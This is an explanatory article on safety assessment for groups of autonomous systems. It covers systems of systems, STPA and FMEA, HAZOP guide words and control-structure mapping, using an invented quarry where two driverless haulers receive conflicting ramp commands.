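# Assessing and Controlling Safety When Several Autonomous Systems Work Together

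## Why safe parts do not add up to a safe whole

Multi-agent safety assessment is the study of how several autonomous systems that share a place or a task could cause harm together, and of the limits engineers can put on them to prevent it. The systems may be drones, driverless trucks, uncrewed ships or computer programs. At least some are agents, meaning they choose their own actions without step-by-step human direction. The subject is part of safety engineering and draws heavily on systems theory, which engineers first used for the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s.

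Most safety work on a driverless truck concerns the truck itself. Its maker tests the brakes, sensors and driving software, and shows that the truck behaves safely in the conditions the maker expected. Once the truck works among other machines, its safety also depends on what those machines do, what they report, and what their makers assumed about trucks. In *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, Faulkner and Nicholson (2023) point out that software agents are likely to take over the roles human users used to fill in complex systems. They ask how engineers can assure themselves that one such agent is adequately safe, and then what happens when several interact.

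### Members with their own owners and purposes

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) limits the term "system of systems" to groups that pass two tests. The first is operational independence, which means that each member can still do useful work by itself if the group is taken apart. The second is managerial independence, which means that the members do in fact operate independently, and that their managers acquired them separately and keep them going at least partly for purposes of their own. Taken literally, the term would cover almost any machine, including a personal computer, since its disk drive, monitor and processor are each systems too. The literature calls the members "constituent systems", though "member systems" is plainer.

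An air-defence network passes both tests when its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate alone, and no single buyer or commander controls them all. A single missile fails because its motor cannot work apart from its body. Size and distance do not affect the result. If one owner bought the whole network and removed whatever let the parts work alone, it would become an ordinary system again. Groups that pass both tests still differ in how far a central authority can give their members orders, and Maier traced many problems in building such groups to developers who overestimated their control.

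Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for hazard analysts, describe a case from the coast of Washington state that shows why independence matters for safety analysis. A car-rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on local ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device and disabled the cars on deck. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Both the device and the ferries had worked as intended, but a rental company and a ferry line have little reason to study each other's systems.

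### Accidents with nothing broken

The same thing can happen inside a single plant. *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (Leveson, 2004) recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when a signal reported low oil in a gearbox. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, which kept the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

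Every component had worked as specified, and a more reliable computer would still have frozen the controls. Leveson uses cases like this to separate reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and an engineer can estimate it for a single valve. Safety is a property of the whole plant, so an engineer cannot judge whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in and what the parts around it do.

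In Leveson's general model of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a loss is a harm that people with a stake in the system want to avoid, such as a death or a wrecked machine. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when conditions around the system are bad enough. Toxic gas escaping from a plant is a hazard even when the wind carries it away from the town. A safety constraint is a condition that the system, or one agent in it, must satisfy to prevent a hazard. The reactor's constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst flows, so the software always had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

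In STAMP, accidents happen because the constraints on how the parts behave and interact are not adequately enforced. A broken part can be the reason, but Leveson argues that the main problem in computer-controlled systems is that the software never had the right constraints.

Enforcement requires a controller, meaning any person, program or agent that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of the process. This process model consists of the controller's assumptions about the process and about other controllers, whether they are stored in software variables or in an operator's head. Accidents often start when the model does not match the facts. The landing legs of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, carried sensitive touchdown sensors, which gave false signals as the legs unfolded.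 These signals were predictable, but the software requirements did not mention them. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software registered a landing and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

When several controllers act on one process, each also needs to be right about the others. A control dependency exists when one controller can act safely only if another commands, reports, refrains or responds in a certain way. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. According to *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008), no technical malfunction contributed except in the equipment for telling friend from foe. One factor in Leveson's account is an unmet control dependency. The air traffic controller for the northern area thought a surveillance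 officer was tracking aircraft there, but the officer thought her responsibility stopped at the 36th parallel, to the south.

Shared control may also account for a disproportionate share of incidents. Leveson reports a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of joint activity, though these were a small percentage of all areas. The study is decades old and covers one industry, so it is weak evidence about driverless trucks, but it does suggest examining areas of joint activity first.

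### What the failure-based methods still do well

The two best-known older methods trace how component failures affect the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a truck that cannot stop, and works down through AND and OR gates to the component failures that could produce it. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction, with the analyst listing each component in a table, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the whole. In some versions, the analyst also scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiplies the scores to get a priority number between 1 and 125.

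Both methods break the system into parts, which is sound as long as the parts behave the same alone as they do together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a truck has two separate brake circuits and that each fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in a million trips. An engineer needs that number to decide whether a second circuit is worth its cost, and STAMP does not supply it. But the number depends heavily on the assumption of independence and on the failure rates. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

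Redundancy is the usual way to handle unreliable parts, but it helps less with harmful interactions between parts and can introduce new ones. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to guard against software errors. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the system that managed the redundancy.

Even so, Leveson and Qureshi accept that failure-based models work well for broken physical components in relatively simple systems. Industry still uses these models, and SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Includes Criticality Analysis and Design, Supportability* (2026) is a new standard for the failure-mode table.

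### STPA in outline

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. First, the analyst identifies the losses to prevent, the system boundary, the hazards, and the constraints that would rule those hazards out. Second, the analyst diagrams the control structure, showing what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. Third, the analyst identifies the contexts in which giving a command, withholding it, mistiming it, or applying it for the wrong length of time would create a hazard. Each such case is called an unsafe control action. Fourth, the analyst looks for reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command or a process might not carry out a safe one. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) is now a cross-industry standard for the method.

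Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods did, and many more, in less time and for less money. They are describing their own method, and an outside comparison was closer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to the same collision avoidance system for cars. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 were on both lists. STPA explained causes more fully and found hazards of faulty interaction that FMEA missed. FMEA found more component failures and offered a way to rank what it found. Each method was applied by a single analyst, so some of the difference between the lists may be due to the analysts. Still, FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, which suggests that STPA does not make it redundant.

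*A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for something as large as a helicopter operation, and that analysts lack frameworks for deciding which matter most. SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1* (2025) describes newer techniques that can replace or augment traditional ones. For driverless vehicles, augmenting makes more sense because components such as brakes still wear out.

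### An invented quarry

In an invented quarry, two driverless haulers, A and B, carry rock from a loading face at the bottom to a crusher at the top. A single-lane ramp with no room to pass connects the loading face to the crusher. Different firms own and maintain the haulers, and either machine could work at another site next week, so the pair meets Maier's tests on a small scale.

A site-control computer, which plans traffic for the whole quarry, and the human operator of the loading machine can each send either hauler onto the ramp. The operator is the first to know when a hauler is full and may need to move one quickly away from a crumbling face. Leveson and Thomas discuss this pattern, in which two controllers work in parallel on one process. It helps where controllers must act quickly or independently, but it can lead each to make assumptions about the other.

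The loss to prevent is a collision. The hazard is both haulers travelling on the ramp in opposite directions, and the safety constraint is that this must never happen.

For example, hauler B may be waiting empty at the top of the ramp while the operator loads hauler A. Site control checks its record of the ramp, finds it empty, and sends B down. A few seconds later the operator drops the last bucket of rock into A, looks up the ramp, sees nothing as far as the bend, and sends A up. Each hauler has a valid command from a controller with the authority to give it, so both drive onto the ramp.

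Nothing in the invented quarry has failed. The brakes, radios, sensors and software all meet their specifications, and the operator followed the procedure. Site control's process model was accurate when it acted, since the ramp was empty and A was still loading. But the model did not include the command the operator was about to give, and the operator did not know about the command site control had just given. Either command would have been harmless alone, but together they are an unsafe combination. The control dependency runs both ways, because site control can safely send B down only if the operator holds A back, and the operator can safely send A up only if site control holds B.

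The haulers' own obstacle sensors may still prevent a collision, which is why this state is a hazard and not yet a loss. But the sensors offer less protection here than their performance in tests would imply. To stop short of a parked vehicle, a hauler must detect it at least one stopping distance away. Two haulers driving toward each other must detect each other from at least their combined stopping distances, and the bend may hide them until they are closer than that. Even if they stop in time, they are left facing each other on a slope, one of them loaded with rock, until somebody orders one to reverse.

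A failure-mode table for the hypothetical quarry would cover brakes, radios and sensors, but not these events. A fault tree could represent them if the analyst put the two commands under an AND gate. But an analyst looking for failures has little reason to do that, and a correct command has no failure rate to enter.

The quickest fix is to take the ramp command away from the operator. This ends the conflict, but the person who can see the loading face can no longer order a hauler away from it. If the radio link to site control drops while rock is coming loose, hauler A stays where it is.

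## Setting the boundary, the hazards and who can bind whom

Before anyone changes the ramp command in the invented quarry, an assessor has to decide which machines, people and places the assessment covers. It is safer to start from the loss and include everything that can cause or prevent it, whoever owns it. Here that means both haulers, site control, the operator, the ramp and anyone else who might drive onto it. A common error in assessing groups is to draw the boundary around one owner's equipment. If hauler A's owner is paying for the work, it is easiest to assess only hauler A, because the owner has its drawings and can alter it, and to treat site control, the operator and hauler B as surroundings. That analysis would miss the collision hazard, which involves both haulers and the ramp.

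The assessor then lists losses and hazards for the whole group. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat name two losses for a real automated quarry: injury or death, and damaged equipment. Their hazards include a hauler that does not keep a safe distance from people and a hauler that enters a dangerous area. Neither hazard specifies a cause, so each covers a broken sensor, a wrong map and a late message. Another common error is to list a component failure as the hazard. An analyst who starts from "the position sensor fails" will look at sensors and miss the hauler whose sensors work perfectly but which somebody has sent to the wrong place.

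The assessor turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. "A hauler enters an area where people are working" becomes "no hauler may enter an area while people are working there". The invented quarry's ban on opposing travel on the ramp applies to the group as a whole, so it has no effect until somebody with the power to impose it does so.

### Who can impose a constraint

Maier sorted systems of systems into directed, collaborative and virtual, according to how much central authority they have. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) found that US defence systems of systems fell between directed and collaborative, so they added a fourth type, acknowledged. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, defines all four. The first two columns below follow those definitions, and the other two show what they imply for safety.

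| Kind | Central authority | Who can impose a constraint | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | One manager runs the group for set purposes, and members normally work under that manager | The manager, by order | Write the constraint into every member's requirements |
| Acknowledged | The group has its own manager, goals and resources, but members keep their own owners and funding | The manager for shared equipment, and each owner for its own member | Negotiate with each owner, and restrict joint work until they agree |
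| Collaborative | Members take part more or less voluntarily and decide matters together | The members jointly, by denying service to those that do not comply | Get the constraint into the common rules for joining |
| Virtual | The group has no central manager and no agreed purpose | Nobody inside the group | Constrain one member, find an outside authority, or advise against operating |

The rental cars and ferries in Washington state formed a virtual group. An assessor working for the rental company could have solved the problem without the ferry line's help by asking the company to change the anti-theft device so that a moving deck did not trigger it. A member cannot always remove a hazard alone. If hauler A's owner had no influence over anyone else in the invented quarry, A could creep up the ramp and stop at the first sight of B, but B could still run into it. The assessor would then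 need help from someone with power over the site, such as a regulator or the landowner. If nobody with that power would act, the assessor would have to report that nobody controls the hazard and advise keeping A off the ramp.

Suppose a quarry company runs site control in the invented quarry and employs the operator, while two other firms own the haulers. This arrangement makes the group an acknowledged one. The company can order the operator to call site control before using the ramp. It cannot reprogram the haulers to refuse a conflicting command, but it can ask for that change when it next hires haulers.

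According to SEBoK, most real groups mix the four kinds and change over time. The assessor should therefore ask, for each constraint, who can impose it. SEBoK also reports that early work concentrated on acknowledged groups, but that engineers increasingly recognise that most groups are collaborative or virtual. Constraints are hardest to impose on these two kinds.

### Describing the group level by level

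An assessor needs a good description of the group before looking for hazards. *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* describes SafeSoS, a procedure for writing one. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat developed it at Mälardalen University, the research institute RISE and Volvo, working from a real quarry where driverless electric haulers carry rock from a movable crusher to a fixed one. People drive the excavator and the wheel loader, a fleet-control server gives the haulers their missions, and a site operator supervises. The team using SafeSoS describes structure and behaviour at each of three levels, which are taken from the Swedish researcher Jakob Axelsson.

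The macro level, based on Axelsson's macro analysis, sets the boundary. The team lists the planned members, other vehicles that might enter the site, and the people at risk, including visitors and rescue crews, who do not know how the machines behave. The team also includes weather, because ice lengthens braking distances and dust degrades sensor data. For behaviour, the team records how people will use the site and what states it passes through, such as morning start-up, normal work, emergency stop and recovery.

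At the meso level, the team records which members communicate, whether directly or through a server, what they send each other, and how one member's state depends on another's. The micro level covers only the details of a single member that matter to the group, such as how a hauler carries out the emergency stop that the site operator triggers for all machines at once.

In the invented quarry, the macro-level diagram would show both haulers and the ramp together. The meso-level diagram would show that the operator and site control have no channel between them. An analyst who started with hauler A's brakes might never draw either diagram.

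The quarry team says that its analysis helped it find risks it might otherwise have overlooked, such as those of taking over a hauler by remote control. This benefit is the developers' own estimate, because no second team worked on the same quarry without SafeSoS.

Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat examined this takeover more closely in *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?* A worker with a handheld remote control sometimes has to remove one hauler from the automatic fleet, for example to repair it. In one design the remote control sends its request to fleet control, and in the other to the hauler. Both designs can leave the hauler disconnected from fleet control before the remote control has connected, possibly with no working emergency stop. The wrong hauler may also respond. The team rated severity from 1 to 10 and added a column for location, because the same error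 has different effects in different places. If the wrong hauler starts to move, it could kill someone in the area where people work on the machines, while on a charger it would damage the charging equipment and stop production.

### Finding hazards with guide words

SafeSoS finds hazards with guide words, a technique from the chemical industry's hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The analyst combines a short guide word with a property of the system to get a deviation. For example, "none" and "coolant flow" give "no coolant flow". The analyst then asks what could cause the deviation and what harm could follow.

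In a group of systems, many of the properties to examine belong to messages. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA for Advanced Quarry Production*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat redefined the HAZOP guide words to fit messages and applied them to eight systems at an electric quarry. "More" can mean that a message goes to too many receivers, and "reverse" that the sender and receiver are swapped. With "late", they found that a hauler might learn the wheel loader's position too late to keep a safe distance, perhaps because of a lost satellite signal. With "other than", they found that a mission might go to the wrong hauler if a person gave the wrong command and the site software did not catch it.

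The remedies in their table are less convincing than the deviations. For the mission sent to the wrong hauler, they recommend an efficient networking protocol, but a better network would still deliver the wrong command. A check on whether the mission suits the hauler would address the cause they listed.

An analyst using guide words would find the hazard in the invented quarry but probably not its cause. SafeSoS applies "more" at the macro level to the number of machines, and "more haulers on the ramp than intended" is close to the hazard. But at the level of messages, both ramp commands are correct, complete and on time. The design does not include the message from the operator to site control that would have prevented the conflict, so the worksheet has no row for it. HAZOP also examines one deviation at a time, and this hazard requires two commands.

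### A truck platoon in which every truck works

In *Using the Unified Architecture Framework to Perform Hazard Analysis for Systems of Systems*, Kihlström, Hause and Fröberg (2023) looked for hazards that arise when no member has failed. Their example is a platoon, a convoy of trucks that drive unusually close together under the control of the leading truck. The trucks may have different makers and owners and may meet on the road. Driving so close saves fuel, but each truck must switch off the adaptive cruise control that would otherwise keep a longer gap.

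The analysts built a model of the platoon in the Unified Architecture Framework, a standard modelling language for large systems. At its centre is a state machine, a diagram of the conditions a truck can be in and the events that move it between them. A truck may be asking to join, following or leading, and a follower may become a leader. They went through the diagram one part at a time, covering trucks that join or leave, outside vehicles that cut in, and platoons that merge. For each part, they listed hazards and wrote a safety goal to prevent or contain them.

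A platoon of trucks climbing a hill illustrates the method. On a 200-metre slope, a truck that can hold 25 metres per second reaches the top in 8 seconds. A truck behind it that can manage only 20 metres per second covers 160 metres in that time, so a 40-metre gap opens even though neither truck is faulty. Other drivers may move into the gap, and the leader can then lose control of the trucks behind them. The safety goal is that the leader must be able to close the gap, dissolve all or part of the platoon, or split it in two. After a split, the truck behind the gap leads the rear part.

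People outside the platoon are responsible for some goals. A leader uses a new truck's reported length, weight, engine power and braking distance to set the distance to it, so the analysts call for inspections to make sure that trucks report correctly. They also consider a common standard for platoon control essential. Assigning these goals to outsiders fits a collaborative group, where no truck owner can impose rules on the rest.

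Other entries are too vague to use as constraints. One hazard is that a truck starts to leave "in an uncontrolled manner", but the entry gives no distance, speed or time that a tester could check. The platoon tables also lack severity ratings, so they do not help an assessor decide which hazard to deal with first.

### What a single-vehicle standard leaves out

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, starts its hazard analysis from an "item", a system or combination of systems that performs all or part of a vehicle-level function, such as steering or the parking brake. Baumgart and colleagues point out that an item cannot extend beyond one vehicle. The standard's vocabulary part, *Road vehicles* (2018), also limits functional safety to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

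The gap on the hill falls outside the standard on both counts, because it exists only between trucks and involves no malfunction. Every maker could complete the analysis for brakes, steering and engine without recording the gap. The analysis can also miss a malfunction that harms only others. A truck that reports the wrong weight may still drive well by itself, so its maker has little reason to treat the report as safety-critical, even though the leader uses it to set a following distance.

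Limiting an analysis to one vehicle makes sense for a manufacturer, which cannot test every truck that its own trucks may follow. It becomes a problem when a group's owners treat a complete set of single-vehicle analyses as an assessment of the group.

The next edition seems likely to keep the limit. ISO's working draft from March 2026, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, still covers systems installed in road vehicles. The German standards body DIN's project entry, *Road vehicles*, gives the draft of the third part the new title "Product development at the item level". Ward (2024), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, expects the new edition in late 2027 and asks what the item should be even inside one car, now that central computers run functions that used to have their own hardware.

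Other standards go further. Task 209 in the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* is an analysis of hazards unique to a system of systems. It includes people as part of the group and links each hazard to the parties it concerns, but contractors have to do the analysis only if their contract requires it. For quarries, the closest match is ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining — Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system safety* (2019), which ISO confirmed as current in 2024. It covers driverless machines and their associated systems and infrastructure. An assessor dealing with haulers from two firms would still have to decide whether they form one machine system or two.

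The most relevant new work is in defence. Inge and Williams (2023), in *IEC 63187*, describe a planned international standard for systems whose parts come from different suppliers, follow different standards and are at different stages of their life cycles. IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), the version sent to national committees for a vote, has a section on who owns a hazard. DIN's *Systems engineering* (2026), the German edition from August, is still a draft. The US defence department's guide to systems of systems dates from 2008. George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* describes a revision that began in 2025 because the guide had fallen behind research and practice. None of these documents yet provides a general safety standard for civilian groups of systems with several owners.

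### Redmond's hazard classes in the invented quarry

A list of hazard types can help an assessor notice what is missing from a description. Redmond (2007), in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, separates hazards that belong to one member from "emergent" hazards, which exist only because the members work together. He divides the emergent hazards into the last five classes below. The examples are invented.

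| Class | Source of the hazard | Example in the invented quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Single-system | One member alone | Hauler A's brakes fail |
| Interface | A failure or partial performance in one member passes over a defined link and causes harm in another | B's position sensor fails, B reports that it has left the ramp, and site control sends A up |
| Proximity | One member affects another by a route other than a defined link | Dust from A blinds B's obstacle sensor |
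| Resource | Members share too little of something, or claim the same part of it | A and B both receive the ramp |
| Reconfiguration | The group changes from one state to another | A replacement hauler starts work before site control has a record of it |
| Interoperability | One member interprets a command or data differently from what the sender meant | Site control measures positions from the top of the ramp, and B measures them from the bottom |

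The two conflicting ramp commands create a resource hazard. Redmond's example is an automated air traffic system that gives two aircraft the same airspace. The ramp conflict is not an interface hazard, because nothing failed and so no failure passed between members. It is not an interoperability hazard either, because both haulers understood their commands correctly. The search technique that Redmond goes on to develop covers only interface hazards, so analysts who used it alone in the invented quarry would find the faulty position report but miss the conflict on the ramp.

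Redmond also argues that joining systems creates new hazards but no new kinds of accident, because an accident needs a release of energy and connecting machines adds no new source of it. The argument holds for collisions, since a hauler can hit something whether or not it belongs to a group, but it fails if the assessor counts lost production as a loss. Two haulers that stop nose to nose can block the ramp for hours without releasing any energy, and neither could do that alone.

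## Mapping who controls what and who depends on whom

The ramp conflict in the invented quarry arose because neither of two controllers had information about the other's commands. An assessor draws the control structure, the diagram from STPA's second step, to find such gaps before they cause harm. Each controller's commands and feedback form a control loop. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) uses such loops to study vehicles that depend on each other's behaviour even though different companies may have designed them.

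### Drawing the control structure

By convention, the assessor draws each controller above whatever it controls, with downward arrows for commands and upward arrows for feedback. In a group, the assessor also draws sideways lines between equals for messages that neither has to obey. If several controllers command the same process, the assessor draws one box for the process, with an arrow from each controller. Inside each controller's box, the assessor writes what that controller believes. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, list four subjects for these beliefs: the process, the controller's collaborators, any other controllers, and the environment.

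Their example is ACAS-X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Air traffic controllers are at the top of the diagram and two aircraft at the bottom, with the flight crews and the two ACAS-X units in between. A sideways line joins the units because they have to coordinate, for example on which aircraft climbs and which descends.

The map needs different lines for commands and messages between peers, because people sometimes confuse the two. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) observed trainees on a five-day course for a Norwegian military drone swarm. The trainees took turns as mission operator, who gives the drones tasks, and vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries. They sometimes misjudged whether a message was a command or came from a peer, especially while switching roles, and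 this contributed to late starts on tasks. The researchers' map separates information ("Drone 2 low battery"), commands ("Track vehicle") and coordination, such as the exchange between two operators swapping roles. One course for one system can't establish how common the confusion is, but a second kind of line is easy to add.

McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, suggest filling in the diagram one function at a time. For each function, the analyst asks what information it needs, where that information comes from, what actions follow, who or what receives them, and what else could influence them. Their example is an automated car that chooses its route with Waze, an app in which drivers report traffic. Asking where the information comes from adds other drivers to the diagram, though they appear nowhere in the car's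 own design, and asking what else could influence the route adds people who might submit false reports.

The assessor should also note who is responsible for the result of each command. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing mismatch in aviation, where one agent has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has to monitor the other, which is extra work and needs its own feedback line.

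In the diagram of the invented quarry, site control and the operator are side by side at the top, and each has a command arrow to hauler A and another to hauler B. The haulers are controllers too, since each drives itself, and both act on the ramp below them. Position reports run up from the haulers to site control. No line connects site control and the operator because there is no channel between them. An assessor should look in any diagram for two controllers that command the same process with no link between them.

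### Seven ways in which pairs of controllers differ

A missing line can matter more for some pairs than for others. Kopeikin and colleagues describe the structure of an interaction along seven dimensions. The last two columns apply these dimensions to pairs in the invented quarry.

| Dimension | Possible values | Operator and site control | Hauler A and hauler B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Human–human, human–machine, machine–machine | Human–machine | Machine–machine |
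| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer, or a mix | Peer | Peer |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, adversarial | Cooperative | Mixed, since each owner wants its own loads moved |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Disconnected | Disconnected |
| Information exchange | Active (messages), passive (observation), none (prediction) | None | Passive, through obstacle sensors |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Prescribed, but overlapping | Ad hoc, since no rule settles who reverses |
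| Developmental origins | Designed together, or meeting in the field | Designed together by one company | Meeting in the field |

The operator and site control cause the conflict, although they share an employer and a purpose. Each has to predict what the other will do without any basis for the prediction. An assessor might expect the two haulers to be more worrying, because different firms own them and nobody designed them to work together.

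The entry for roles also needs care because doubt about who is ultimately in charge contributes to safety incidents, as *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) warns. The paper separates authority that a team's structure fixes in advance from authority that members allocate as they work. In the quarry, everyone's authority was fixed in advance, but it was still unclear who was in charge because the company let two controllers issue the same command.

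### Nine ways of working together

Kopeikin and colleagues add nine "collaborative dynamics", which cover what controllers do together and how their arrangement changes during the work.

*Lateral coordination* is an exchange between controllers that do not command each other, like the one between the two ACAS-X units. Controllers are *mutually closing control loops* when each supplies something that the other's loop lacks. For example, one drone might carry a load on a cable, outside its camera's view, while a second drone films the load from the side. The first needs the footage to steer, and the second needs the first drone's course to keep the load in view. *Cognitive alignment* means bringing the controllers' models into agreement where the work requires it. The Norwegian trainees were only partly aligned with their drones. The drones' emergency behaviour worked reliably, but the trainees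 were unsure which sensor the drones would favour and whether a task would continue.

Controllers have *shared authority* when more than one may command the same process, as with the quarry's two dispatchers or the driver-assistance systems in a car. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) examined three such driver-assistance systems and found conflicts that would have prevented them from working together on the road.

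In a *transfer of authority*, one controller takes over a command or a process from another. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) sets out rules for a task that a person and a machine take turns controlling. Control passes from the person to the machine only if both agree. It can return to the person by agreement, but the person can also take it without the machine's agreement. A diagram of this arrangement needs to include a signal informing the machine that it has lost control, because without that signal the machine may keep issuing commands. McDermott and Folds add that the two sides may have to share their intent, rules, plans, capabilities and limits, possibly without being able to communicate freely.

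*Dynamic authority* means that the commands available to a controller change with circumstances, even if nobody hands over authority. One design that Neogi and colleagues discuss for electric aircraft is a hover mode that engages automatically below a certain ground speed. As the aircraft slows, the automation gains authority, and the pilot may have to keep checking the displays to know whether the automation is flying. Transfers and dynamic authority overlap in practice, and an assessor can record a case under both with little harm.

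The remaining three dynamics change the shape of the diagram. With a *dynamic hierarchy*, controllers change rank relative to each other, as when a platoon of trucks splits and a follower becomes the leader of the rear part. With *dynamic membership*, controllers or processes join and leave, as when a firm replaces hauler B in the middle of a shift. With *dynamic connectivity*, the links between controllers form and break. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, analysed laser links between aircraft. These links need a clear line of sight and exact pointing, and the atmosphere can degrade them. The aircraft have to coordinate their flying to keep the link, and may depend on that same link to do so.

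A single drawing shows these changes poorly. An analyst can draw the platoon once before the split and once after it, then list what each truck must learn in between. Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, instead builds the nine dynamics into the control structure, so that an analyst has to consider each of them. When applied to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the extended method found causes of unsafe control that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but a second analysis has an advantage over the first whatever method it uses.

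### How common the complicated cases are

Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature by the seven dimensions and the nine dynamics. Some were already in service, such as formation flying and a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Others were proposals, such as drone swarms. On average, the proposals showed more of the nine dynamics than the interactions already in service.

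Neogi and colleagues warn that their sample does not represent all aerospace systems. They explain that they found most of the examples while reading about teaming, and that this reading probably favoured elaborate teamwork. Designers can also include any interaction they like in a proposal, but only those that survive testing and certification remain in a fielded system. The count therefore shows that designers want such systems, but it is much weaker evidence of how complicated the ones that reach service will be.

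### A second way to find dependencies

A control structure shows how members depend on each other through commands and feedback. It can miss a member that could help another but has no command or feedback link to it. Interdependence analysis starts from the work to be done. Roboticists developed it to help design machines that work closely with people.

The analyst breaks a job into tasks and lists what each task requires somebody to sense, decide or do. For each requirement, the analyst marks which members can meet it alone, which can meet it only unreliably or with help, and which cannot meet it at all. The analyst then marks who could help. Wherever one member relies on another, there are three things to check:

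- Observability: can each find out the other's state and what it is doing, as far as the task requires?
- Predictability: can each foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them?
- Directability: can one change what the other does, by an order, a request or advice?

In an invented example, hauler A has to drive up the ramp with a full load, so somebody has to know that the ramp is clear beyond the bend. Neither A nor the operator can see past the bend, but hauler B, waiting at the top, can see down the upper half. B could therefore help A, though the control structure has no message line between them. To use that help, A would need to observe what B's sensors detect. B would also have to be predictable, because a report that the upper half is clear is useless if B then drives onto it. A cannot direct B to wait, so site control would have to do that.

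Interdependence analysis suits the early stage of a design, when the team is still deciding who does what, and work in which people and machines help each other informally. It is weaker for safety work because it starts from the job to be done and has no list of losses. Kopeikin and colleagues similarly find that models of teamwork in general focus more on performance than on safety and seldom cover the wider system. The control structure suits a group whose commands and controllers are already settled, and it leads directly to the search for commands that are unsafe in combination. For the quarry, it would make sense to draw the control structure for the whole site and use interdependence analysis only for tasks where a hazard could arise, such as the trip up the ramp. The analysis tables grow with every member and requirement, so covering the whole site would take a long time.

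### The quarry's dependency table

A table is a good place to collect the dependencies that both methods produce. Each row records who needs something, what it is, who must supply it, how fresh it must be, and what happens without it. Assessors are most tempted to leave the freshness column vague, but simple arithmetic will often give a figure. Suppose the invented ramp is 300 metres long and the haulers drive at 5 metres per second, so a trip takes 60 seconds. Each hauler needs 20 metres to stop.

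Site control depends on position reports from the haulers. A hauler waiting at the line 10 metres from the ramp could cover that distance in 2 seconds, so if its last report is older than that, it may already be on the ramp. A late report that a hauler has left the ramp matters less, because it only keeps the next one waiting.

The operator and site control each need the other to hold a hauler back until the hauler already moving is off the ramp, which takes at least 60 seconds. A message that the ramp is empty is not enough, however recent, because the sender might order a hauler onto the ramp a second later.

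Suppose the bend hides the haulers from each other's sensors until they are 30 metres apart. Their combined stopping distance is 40 metres, so each needs to get the other's position from another source, and every second of delay brings them 10 metres closer.

| Who needs it | What it needs | From whom | How fresh | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site control | Each hauler's position | That hauler | At most 2 seconds old | It treats a hauler on the ramp as one still waiting |
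| Site control | A hold on haulers at the bottom | Operator | In force from before B moves until B is off the ramp | The operator sends A up towards B |
| Operator | A hold on haulers at the top | Site control | In force from before A moves until A is off the ramp | Site control sends B down towards A |
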